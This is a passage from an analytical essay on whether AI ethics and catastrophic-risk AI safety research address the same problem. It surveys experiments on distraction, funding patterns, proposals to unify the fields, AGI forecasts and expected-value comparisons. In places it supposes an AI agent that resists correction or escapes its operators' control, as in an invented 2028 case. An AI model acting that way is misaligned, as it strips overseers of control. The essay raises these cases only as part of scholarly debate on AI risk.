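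Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want "AI safety" to cover all work on reducing harm from AI, concede much of this. They agree that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that transparency doesn't either if people have a right to understand decisions about them whether or not the explanation prevents harm. They give the example of algorithmic recourse, in which a rejected applicant learns what would have changed the outcome, such as a higher income. Its main purpose is to help the applicant understand and perhaps challenge the decision, and it may not improve later decisions. Accountability also aims mainly at justice for people whom a system has already harmed. They also note that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and measurable, while some fairness researchers question both assumptions.

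The critics' best argument is that the two fields diagnose failures differently and so arrive at different remedies. It is their best because it doesn't depend on any forecast. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, AI safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while AI ethics scholars trace it to a social system that carries old inequities into the software. The ethics scholars' diagnosis leads to public participation in design and stronger regulation, and a better objective would not replace either.

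However, the distinction between justice and harm doesn't match the division between the two communities, because both fields deal with both. Much of AI ethics is about harm. Buolamwini and Gebru counted errors in face classifiers, and a company could reduce those errors without asking who authorised the product. Catastrophic risk also raises questions of legitimacy. If a few companies are taking a 10% chance with everyone's lives, people can object that nobody gave the companies permission, even if no one gets hurt.

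Lazar doesn't want the fields to separate. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) call the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate, but they want to change the field. At a workshop he helped to organise, Lazar said that the best hope of setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an understanding of power, according to Stanford Ethics in Society.

### Does existential risk crowd out present harms?

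*Nature* put the distraction claim in the title of a June 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards and colleagues argue that the distraction might happen because governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They also expect some rules to conflict. Restricting the open release of models to stop a rogue AI, for example, could make it harder to keep AI companies transparent and to prevent monopolies.

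Even if the two fields compete for attention, that doesn't make the problems separate, since prevention and treatment of a single disease also compete for a hospital's budget. It also isn't obvious that the fields do compete. Häggström sketches two possibilities. If the amount of attention people give to the dangers of AI is fixed, whatever one field gains the other loses. But news about extinction may instead make people care more about AI in general, and some of that interest could reach AI ethics.

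Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest test. They conducted three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

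The table gives the main effects of the existential-risk headlines. A figure of +0.25 means readers of those headlines gave ratings that were, on average, a quarter of a point higher than the control group's. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses. A dash means the table has no figure for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
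|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk and generally did not make them less worried about immediate harms. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which just missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051). If real, the drop would support the distraction claim, but it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group of that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is weaker than evidence that it doesn't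 happen.

The design also has a limit that more participants would not remove. Distraction depends on attention being scarce, but participants using a rating scale can give both dangers a nine. Reading a few headlines in one afternoon is also a poor substitute for months of news coverage.

Friedrich's 2023 survey of students, done for a four-week course project, also counts against the claim that AI safety distracts from AI ethics. Students prompted to think about AI safety were more supportive of solving problems in AI ethics, and those who worried about one tended to worry about the other. The project was small and surveyed a narrow group, so it adds only a little evidence.

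A late-2025 message test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did force people to choose. It showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which was the most and which the least compelling. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last. The researchers, who take the risk of extinction seriously, concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. The test measured which messages persuade people, not whether one concern pushes out another. Still, the results make it harder to believe that talk of extinction has captured the public. They also give AI ethics scholars little encouragement, since inequality was among the weaker themes.

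Häggström cites Grunewald, who examined how AI ethics fared in 2023 after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the catastrophic-risk side, compared Google searches, followers on X, new policies and grants. Interest in most AI ethics scholars and organisations held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, attention to existential risk had little or no effect on most of these searches, though it was associated with fewer searches about copyright. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. At the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, by contrast, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk.

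All of this happened during the boom that followed ChatGPT, when interest in almost everything about AI was growing. AI ethics gained, but Grunewald's figures can't rule out that it would have gained more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Money, lawmakers and laboratories

Grants show a similar pattern. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period.

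Catastrophic-risk research has had very large backers, including Open Philanthropy, with $530 million, and the British government, which Lazar and Nelson report invested £100 million in 2023 in a taskforce on the most general AI models. A leading AI ethics institute such as DAIR, by contrast, has relied on grants of about a million dollars. These sums cover different years and different kinds of work, so they can't show which field is winning. The gap existed before 2023, so the extinction statement can't have caused it, but the gap may still affect who gets heard. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* describes AI safety as a well-funded and well-connected community that increasingly sets the terms of debate.

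This is closer to what the critics fear than anything Hoes and Gilardi measured. Whittaker's complaint was about regulation, which ordinary newspaper readers don't write. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that when the public ranks an issue low, as it does with AI, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments therefore tested the people least relevant to the critics' claim.

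No comparable experiment exists for legislators, though there are hints that the meaning of safety in law has changed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety included protection from discrimination and bias, with California's SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 bill about the most powerful models. A proper test of the distraction claim would check whether lawmakers who took up catastrophic risk then dropped bills on bias or surveillance, or whether they did more about AI overall. Sanders's panel raises the same question.

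A useful test of whether existential risk has diverted funding from AI ethics would compare grantmakers that turned to existential risk after 2023 with similar ones that didn't. Open Philanthropy's spending is weak evidence of diversion, because a foundation already devoted to extinction risk might never have paid for audits of hiring software.

The most suggestive evidence concerns the companies. Lazar and Nelson wrote in July 2023 that the major AI firms were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. If managers moved money from one to the other, that would directly support the distraction claim. But they may have cut those teams to save money, regardless of what anyone said about extinction. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need the companies' yearly budgets and staff numbers for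 each kind of work.

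## The case for treating both as one problem

People who want to bring AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research together ask for very different things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go furthest, calling for a single field with shared conferences, shared funders and no separate teams. Other writers claim only that the two kinds of harm have the same causes, and some would settle for joint support of a few laws, or a truce.

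### Choosing the best definition

The Safety Conception defines AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't claim that the term already has this meaning, but they think many researchers would accept the definition if they saw it and would then go on acting as if the field were about catastrophe. The Wikipedia article they quote has the same tension. It defines AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

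One approach is to ask which definition people ought to use, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. It involves working out what a concept is for, then comparing candidate definitions by how well they serve that purpose. The method suits this dispute because how a field is defined affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult.

In their view, a definition of AI safety should explain why the projects that everyone already counts as AI safety belong together, and it should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They compare the Safety Conception with the narrower Catastrophic Conception and with the Engineering Conception. The last of these treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, in which people identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They find the Engineering Conception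 in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who also wanted to unite the two communities, but through a common method.

The Safety Conception explains well what different kinds of research have in common. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would seek power and a programmer who writes software to flag unusual inputs are both trying to prevent harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception does not easily explain why most experiments on present-day models count as part of the field, because the same experiments bear on small harms as well as large ones. The Engineering Conception would exclude Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence and proposals to license very large training runs, since neither uses engineering methods.

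For the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one definition. In the "Safe Scenario", the community ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent, and governments consult people according to how much they know about preventing harm. The other two rank projects the same way, but one favours only work on future catastrophes and the other only work that uses engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that each restriction would leave more harm unprevented.

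They also recommend practical changes. Research on social harms and research on catastrophic harms should appear in the same venues, and someone should found a new conference if no existing one can take both. Researchers who study toxic language should follow work on the inner workings of models, and those who study deception by AI should learn from research on misinformation. AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders should be willing to fund projects that never mention catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* likewise proposes shared research programmes and venues, and calls integration "necessary and feasible".

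### Would a single field rank projects by merit?

The result of comparing the three communities follows almost from logic alone. Someone who picks the best items from a long list can't do worse than someone who picks from only part of it, provided both judge the items correctly. Real funders make mistakes, so a longer list can lead them to a worse choice.

Suppose a panel can fund only one project. Project A would prevent 100 units of harm, but its value depends on systems that nobody has built, so the panel cautiously estimates 20. Project B would prevent 50 units of harm from a system already in use, and the panel estimates this correctly. A panel that considers both will choose B and prevent 50 fewer units of harm than it could have. A panel that funds only catastrophic-risk research will choose A for a bad reason, but it will prevent more harm. The narrow panel loses this advantage if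 funders tend to overrate dramatic dangers, so the argument for one field depends on which mistakes a panel considering both would make.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophic-risk research would lose only its automatic priority. Their reply rests on the same assumption, so it holds only if the field ranks projects well.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) come nearest to a test in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited mostly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a young organisation that brings both communities together, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. The survey was mainly about research with human participants, such as interviews, field studies and experiments on how people use chatbots.

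Bo and colleagues asked researchers to rate four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. Technical researchers, social researchers and governance specialists gave similar ratings of severity, though governance specialists thought the risks more imminent. But when asked which methods would help with each risk, technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people than social researchers did, and technical researchers also collaborated least across disciplines. One technical interviewee suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers, while a social researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale don't see how much they can learn from ten well-chosen people.

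This matters for ranking by merit, because people who agree about how bad a harm is can still disagree about which project would reduce it. A mixed panel has to decide what counts as good evidence, and its members learned different answers in their training. Cost also influences what research gets done. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000. Some students reported that their supervisors discouraged work with human participants.

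Interviewees liked having a shared conference, but one governance researcher said "the safety groups have money and presence", and a social researcher said the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". Bo and colleagues also warn that top-down unification can lead to academic gatekeeping, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini hope a broad field will end.

The study did not observe any panel ranking projects, and not all the technical researchers in its sample worked on catastrophic risk. The interviewees volunteered, so they probably already had an interest in research with people. Still, the evidence suggests that social research could lose out in a shared field. Catastrophic-risk researchers fear that such a field would neglect their speculative work, but at IASEAI it was the social researchers who felt outnumbered. A single field might therefore need some protected places for social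 research, an arrangement that Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject when it favours catastrophic risk.

### Is a shared aim a shared problem?

A field could rank its projects perfectly without its members working on one problem. The Safety Conception groups research by its aim, and people can pursue the same aim against unrelated dangers. Food inspectors and road engineers both want fewer people to die, but nothing an inspector learns about salmonella will make a junction safer. If a difference between two harms counts only when it changes the cause, the remedy or the way research must be done, a common aim does not settle whether they are one problem.

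The journalist Reed Albergotti has made a similar objection. Albergotti compares broad definitions of AI safety to requiring the US agency that protects workers from physical harm to also prevent discrimination and retrain people who have lost their jobs. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, quote Albergotti as an example of the worry that the field will become overloaded and its central term vague. They take the phrase "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how words such as "bullying" and "trauma" came to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones.

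Fearnley and Habli compare newer uses of "safety" with its usual meaning in safety science, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By that standard, systemic injustice and existential risk are both later additions. Catastrophic-risk researchers who complain that others have stretched "safety" to cover bias have therefore stretched it too.

They don't say whether the change is good overall. A wide definition encourages developers to consider more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have dealt with. But separating safety, ethics and governance can help to settle who is responsible for what, and can make misleading claims easier to spot. Fearnley and Habli cite research on "safetywashing", in which developers present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, and a vague term makes this easier. Harding and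 Kirk-Giannini apply the same word to developers who hide behind distant catastrophes, so a company can evidently exploit a narrow definition too.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's one argument about the problem itself is that a language model's hate speech and its instructions for making bombs both come from the text it learned from. They add that some feared catastrophes, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are "scaled up" versions of harms that social researchers already study.

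This is a claim about causes, so it is the right kind of evidence. But in the first example a model gives a person something harmful they asked for, and the second example is about political power. Neither resembles an AI agent that resists correction, the danger that most worries Christiano and Hinton. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note in their criticism of the Engineering Conception that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents. Their causal argument therefore works better for misuse and damage to institutions than for loss of control.

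### Shared causes

A second group of writers focuses more on shared causes than on how to organise the research. They argue that present harms and future catastrophes both come from misspecified objectives (targets that measure something other than what people want), corporate incentives to release products quickly, and the concentration of power in a few unaccountable companies. The best-known statement of the argument about objectives is *The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the science writer Brian Christian. He treats biased software and game-playing programs that find perverse ways to score points as examples of machines learning something other than what their makers intended. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), Luke Thorburn and his co-writers, like Bristow and colleagues, name competitive pressure and limited accountability as root causes. They also name the "control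 problem", the difficulty of writing complex human aims into code.

If these writers are right, the two fields have one problem even if they never share a conference. The claim can also be partly true, since the three causes are independent. Competition might lead companies to cut corners on both fairness and control, for example, while the technical faults in the two areas had nothing in common.

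### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas set aside whether the problems are the same and borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they support the same decision for different reasons and leave the reasons unsettled. Stix and Maas say it suits cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a practical decision is urgent. Their historical example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different moral and religious traditions could accept without agreeing on why people have rights.

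They suggest four areas where this could work in AI policy: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, measures against disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that shape what people see and believe. As an example of the last, suppose a legislature considers a bill that would require governments and companies to disclose when they use AI to influence political opinions and to open those systems to outside auditors. An AI ethics scholar may support the bill because the systems manipulate people now and the people who run them answer to no one. A catastrophic-risk researcher may support it because a future regime could use such systems to keep its own values in place permanently, which philosophers call value lock-in. Both can support the bill even if the scholar thinks lock-in is far-fetched and the researcher thinks present manipulation is a minor matter.

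This approach can fail when someone amends the bill. If a lobbyist proposes to exempt all but the few most powerful systems, the catastrophic-risk researcher may accept, because a crude program in a small firm can't lock in anybody's values. The AI ethics scholar will object, because a crude program can still deceive voters. The two never discussed how far their agreement went, so they discover its limits only when they disagree about the amendment. Stix and Maas call such agreements potentially "brittle" for this reason and regard them as a stopgap. They also warn that agreements on vague principles, such as that developers should act responsibly, can hide the disagreement without producing any policy. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be specific enough.

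Stix and Maas support cooperation with examples from older technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, American scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003, and Stix and Maas suggest they missed a chance to influence how governments handled the technology. These are a few selected cases, and the missile scientists agreed about the danger as well as the policy, so the examples are weak evidence that people can work together while disagreeing about the danger.

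The events of 2023 are a harder test of incompletely theorized agreement. The pause letter's signatories and its *Stochastic Parrots* critics agreed on watermarks, but they did not reach this kind of agreement because the critics thought the letter's reasons themselves did harm. The two sides can leave their reasons unsettled only if each can tolerate hearing the other's in public. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* mentions a concession that might help. Some people in AI ethics want those who warn about extinction to acknowledge that such talk benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

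Legal arguments for cooperation require less trust between researchers. A Lawfare article on AI regulation describes the two kinds of risk as "mostly complementary", because each strengthens the case for overseeing AI from design and training through to changes after release. It treats many rules against present harms as first steps towards regulating advanced systems. A legislator could accept this argument without any agreement between researchers, although it shows only that some remedies overlap.

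### Putting both in the same table

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made an early, modest case for treating the two as one problem in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that short-term issues, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, have many connections to the long-term risk of broadly superhuman AI, so it is a mistake to see them as disconnected. But problems can be closely connected and still be separate, as poor housing and poor schooling are.

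Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that both camps use ordinary risk management, which combines the probability of an event with its consequences. A chemical company may face a likely spill this year and, much later, the end of its whole business model. Competent managers plan for both and don't treat concern about one as a distraction from the other. Sætra and Danaher plot AI risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. They place bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact, and tentatively place human extinction through runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact. An organisation can then tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to somebody else or stop the activity that causes it, and its effort should be in proportion to the risk.

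The grid would improve many arguments by making people say whether they doubt the probability of a harm or its size, but they would still disagree about where the entries go. Hubinger, whose estimate is above 10%, would not accept "low likelihood", and Bender would probably reject the row altogether. Sætra and Danaher concede that some critics see the choice of risks to assess as itself political, and that Bender regards people concerned with existential risk as "not natural allies". They doubt that such critics would fill in a grid, but see a slim chance of a détente on a few policies, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI. A grid also lists extinction and bias separately, so anyone who uses one accepts that they are different risks, even if a single organisation manages both.

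### Allies against the accelerationists

Häggström suggests that the two camps could unite against a third, the AI accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that excessive caution and regulation will delay AI's benefits. He names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun as members of this third camp.

Häggström finds that among AI ethicists, catastrophic-risk researchers and accelerationists, people have proposed every possible alliance of two camps against the third. At a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and the AI ethics scholar Melanie Mitchell argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that existential risk from AI is not real. Émile Torres puts catastrophic-risk researchers and accelerationists on the same side because the two movements have common roots. On this view, catastrophic-risk researchers who now call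 for a slowdown will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström prefers an alliance of AI ethicists and catastrophic-risk researchers against the accelerationists, because both groups want developers to proceed with caution.

He used to find Torres's pairing absurd, but now sees some evidence for it in the behaviour of the leading companies. Torres's prediction is about the future, so an alliance formed today can't refute it. But the prediction isn't a strong reason to refuse help now, since two groups can block a bad law together this year and still oppose each other over superintelligence later.

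A bigger obstacle is how the camps treat each other. Häggström finds that demands for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and that catastrophic-risk researchers hardly ever object to the actual work of AI ethics scholars. He acknowledges that he mostly sympathizes with catastrophic-risk research. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that AI ethics scholars have heard people in the alignment community call their concerns dumb, and that some lost their jobs for raising them. The two accounts assign the blame differently, but both explain why a seemingly natural alliance has been hard to form.

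Häggström ends his essay with an appeal from the blogger Scott Alexander, written two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when users had already tricked it into giving drug recipes and racist slurs. Alexander told people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it to get on the same side, because the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". His claim that one technical failure lies behind both fears is stronger than an alliance needs, since allies need only a common opponent. The essay reappeared in 2026 as a chapter in a book of debates on AI ethics. In its abstract, Häggström claims only that the conflict between the two camps rests mostly on misunderstandings and that, if there has to be a conflict, they should join forces against the accelerationists.

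### Four ways to deal with the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, ask how researchers in one field should treat the other. They distinguish four modes by how seriously a researcher engages with the other field's positions and how far the researcher brings the concerns of both fields together.

| | Keeps the fields' concerns apart | Brings the fields' concerns together |
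|---|---|---|
| **Little engagement with the other field's positions** | Disengagement: researchers get on with their own work and avoid the dispute | Compartmentalised coexistence: both sets of concerns appear side by side, but nobody discusses where they conflict |
| **Serious engagement with the other field's positions** | Radical confrontation: researchers try to discredit the other side | Critical bridging: researchers look for common ground and state openly what they still disagree about |

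Each mode has some use. Confrontation can reveal whose evidence a field trusts and how money affects its judgements, but it often turns into attacks on people's motives. Disengagement, the approach most papers in both fields take, lets researchers finish their work without a quarrel but leaves caricatures of the other side uncorrected. Coexistence can hold a coalition together when dealing with regulators, but it neglects problems that fall between the two fields.

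Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish critical bridging between the communities from bridging between the moral and political outlooks behind them and bridging on particular research problems. They argue only for the last. They doubt that merging the communities is feasible, since the two have different priorities and funders. They also think a merger may not be desirable, because separate groups can follow independent lines of inquiry and a forced synthesis might dilute both.

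Here they disagree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about what happens once the two fields share institutions. A shared conference can easily produce mere coexistence, with parallel sessions and polite references to the other side, and Bo and colleagues heard complaints of this kind about IASEAI. Critical bridging depends less on institutions and more on researchers, who have to identify a specific question that both fields need answered. One of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples is the open release of models, where Richards and colleagues also expected a conflict. Catastrophic-risk researchers worry about misuse of open models, while AI ethics scholars worry about the power that closed models give a few companies, so neither field can settle the question alone.

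## Whether time and severity divide the two

As the example of the two bridges showed, a difference in timing or severity separates two problems only if it changes their cause, their remedy or the way researchers have to work. People who want to keep AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research apart usually mention that the harms AI ethics studies are happening now and that a catastrophe would be far worse. Both points are true, if such a catastrophe is possible, but they don't by themselves show that the two fields address separate problems.

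### Four meanings of "long-term"

Many writers describe the division as one between near-term and long-term issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a paper for the AIES conference, argue that these words mix up four dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
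- Certainty: whether to study well-understood issues or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study harms of every size or mainly those that could be very large.

All four are matters of degree, and people often switch between them, even within a single pair of definitions. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues mainly by technology, as those that arise when AI is much more advanced.

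Suppose a bank uses a program that refuses mortgages to Black applicants more often than to white applicants with the same finances. The table compares this harm with an imagined case in which an AI agent escapes its operators' control in 2028.

| Dimension | Biased mortgage program | AI agent that escapes control in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | More advanced than today's |
| Impacts | Families lose homes now, and their children inherit less wealth | Damage could begin within days and might never end |
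| Certainty | High for the refusals, low for their effect on wealth in 2080 | Low |
| Extremity | Moderate for one bank, larger if most banks buy the program | Up to human extinction |

The mortgage program has near-term capabilities but long-term impacts. The escaped agent needs more advanced technology, but its first effects could arrive while the refused applicants' children are still in school. Prunkl and Whittlestone fear that researchers neglect cases like the mortgage program, where a current system may have very long-lasting consequences, because neither camp sees them as its own. Most of their own work is on such cases.

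Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the vague terms lead people to argue without addressing each other's claims. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, expressed doubt about the usefulness of early work by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

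### When "long-term" means a few years

Ng's comparison works only while the dangerous technology is far away. In 2024 Häggström proposed abandoning the terms "near-term" and "long-term" because forecasts had shortened so much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 analysis, which he regards as the most ambitious of its period, had put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024, many estimates were less than ten years. He wrote that calling something "long-term" invites confusion when leading experts think it may happen this decade.

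Forecasts have shortened again since then. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Earlier in 2026 he reportedly said three to five years, though outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

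The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a decisive step even sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather have it than a team of the world's best human researchers. The main reason for the forecast was an estimate by METR, which tests what AI models can do, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. A surprise that large is a reason to take the new evidence seriously but also to be cautious about the new date.

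METR itself measures something narrower than general intelligence. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers estimate how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, then fit a curve that predicts how often a model succeeds as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

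A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and compares them with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and work is enormous. He compared extrapolations from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

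Recent forecasters, however, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI researchers and Todd himself did too, though to a lesser degree. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same correction held for Hassabis's forecast, which is a big assumption over a longer period, AGI would arrive in two to nine years.

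Even nine years is soon enough to defeat the argument that catastrophic risk can wait until people have dealt with present harms. The same legislators may consider a law against biased lending and a law on advanced AI, and the same company may release a mortgage program and then a dangerous agent. Anyone who wants to postpone work on catastrophic risk now has to dispute the forecasts, as Naam does, or argue that nothing useful can be done yet.

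Part of the horizon argument survives, because researchers can't test a system that nobody has built, however soon they expect it. But this difference in method falls under Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions of capabilities and certainty rather than time. Short forecasts also affect which catastrophic-risk research is worth doing, since a theoretical programme that needs 15 years loses much of its value if the danger arrives in three.

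### A sum in lives

Severity seems a stronger ground for separation than time, because extinction is worse than any harm AI has caused so far. An invented case shows how far the comparison goes. Suppose that harm from current systems will certainly cost 10 million lives, and that advanced AI has a probability *p* of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths from advanced AI is *p* multiplied by 8 billion. The two losses are equal when

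*p* = 10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00125, or 0.125%.

That is one chance in 800. Above it, the expected loss from extinction is larger.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Larger expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | Certain harm |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | Certain harm |
| 0.125% | 10 million | Equal |
| 1% | 80 million | Extinction |
| 10% | 800 million | Extinction |

Paul Christiano's estimate of 10–20% and Evan Hubinger's of more than 10% are far above the break-even point. Emily Bender, who denies that current research leads towards a thinking machine, would presumably put *p* far below it. This disagreement about probability is enough to lead them to different answers, even if they agree about ethics.

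Counting future generations can change the priorities of people whose estimates fall in between. If 100 million people were born every year for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. Counting each of them as equal to a life today lowers the break-even point to about one in 10 million. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.01% would then switch from prioritizing the certain harm to prioritizing the prevention of extinction. Hubinger would prioritize preventing extinction either way. Many philosophers reject counting future lives this way because they don't think people who never exist can lose anything.

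Another moral disagreement has a much smaller effect on the answer. If the 10 million victims are among the world's poorest people and an ethicist counts each of their lives three times, the break-even point rises to somewhat less than 0.375%. It doesn't quite triple because extinction would kill the rest of the world's poorest people too. The extra weight changes the choice only for someone whose estimate falls in the narrow range between the old and new break-even points.

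The sum so far compares harms, but a funder has to compare how much harm its money can prevent, which depends on tractability. If the risk is 10%, research that cut it by one part in 80 would save as many lives, on average, as a programme that prevented all 10 million certain deaths. If no research can reduce the risk, its size is no reason to fund research. Ng's remark about Mars is best read as a claim about tractability.

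The sum can therefore help those who accept its inputs to set priorities, but it gives no information about causes. If researchers discovered that the biased mortgage program and the escaped agent had the same fault in their training, the numbers in the table would not change. The sum also leaves out wrongs that have no death toll, such as a welfare office deciding people's claims without any right of appeal.

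Severity does affect research in one way, since nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. But that is because the loss is permanent, and not every enormous loss is permanent.

### How low the bar should be

If a loss is large enough, even a small chance of it deserves attention. The philosopher Huw Price thinks people debating AI in public keep forgetting this. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he complains in particular about the *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that *Nature* could not have been certain enough to dismiss the risk, not that the risk is real.

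Price follows the philosopher Heather Douglas in observing that people set standards of proof by how bad an error would be. Emergency doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be far worse than investigating it needlessly, so Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

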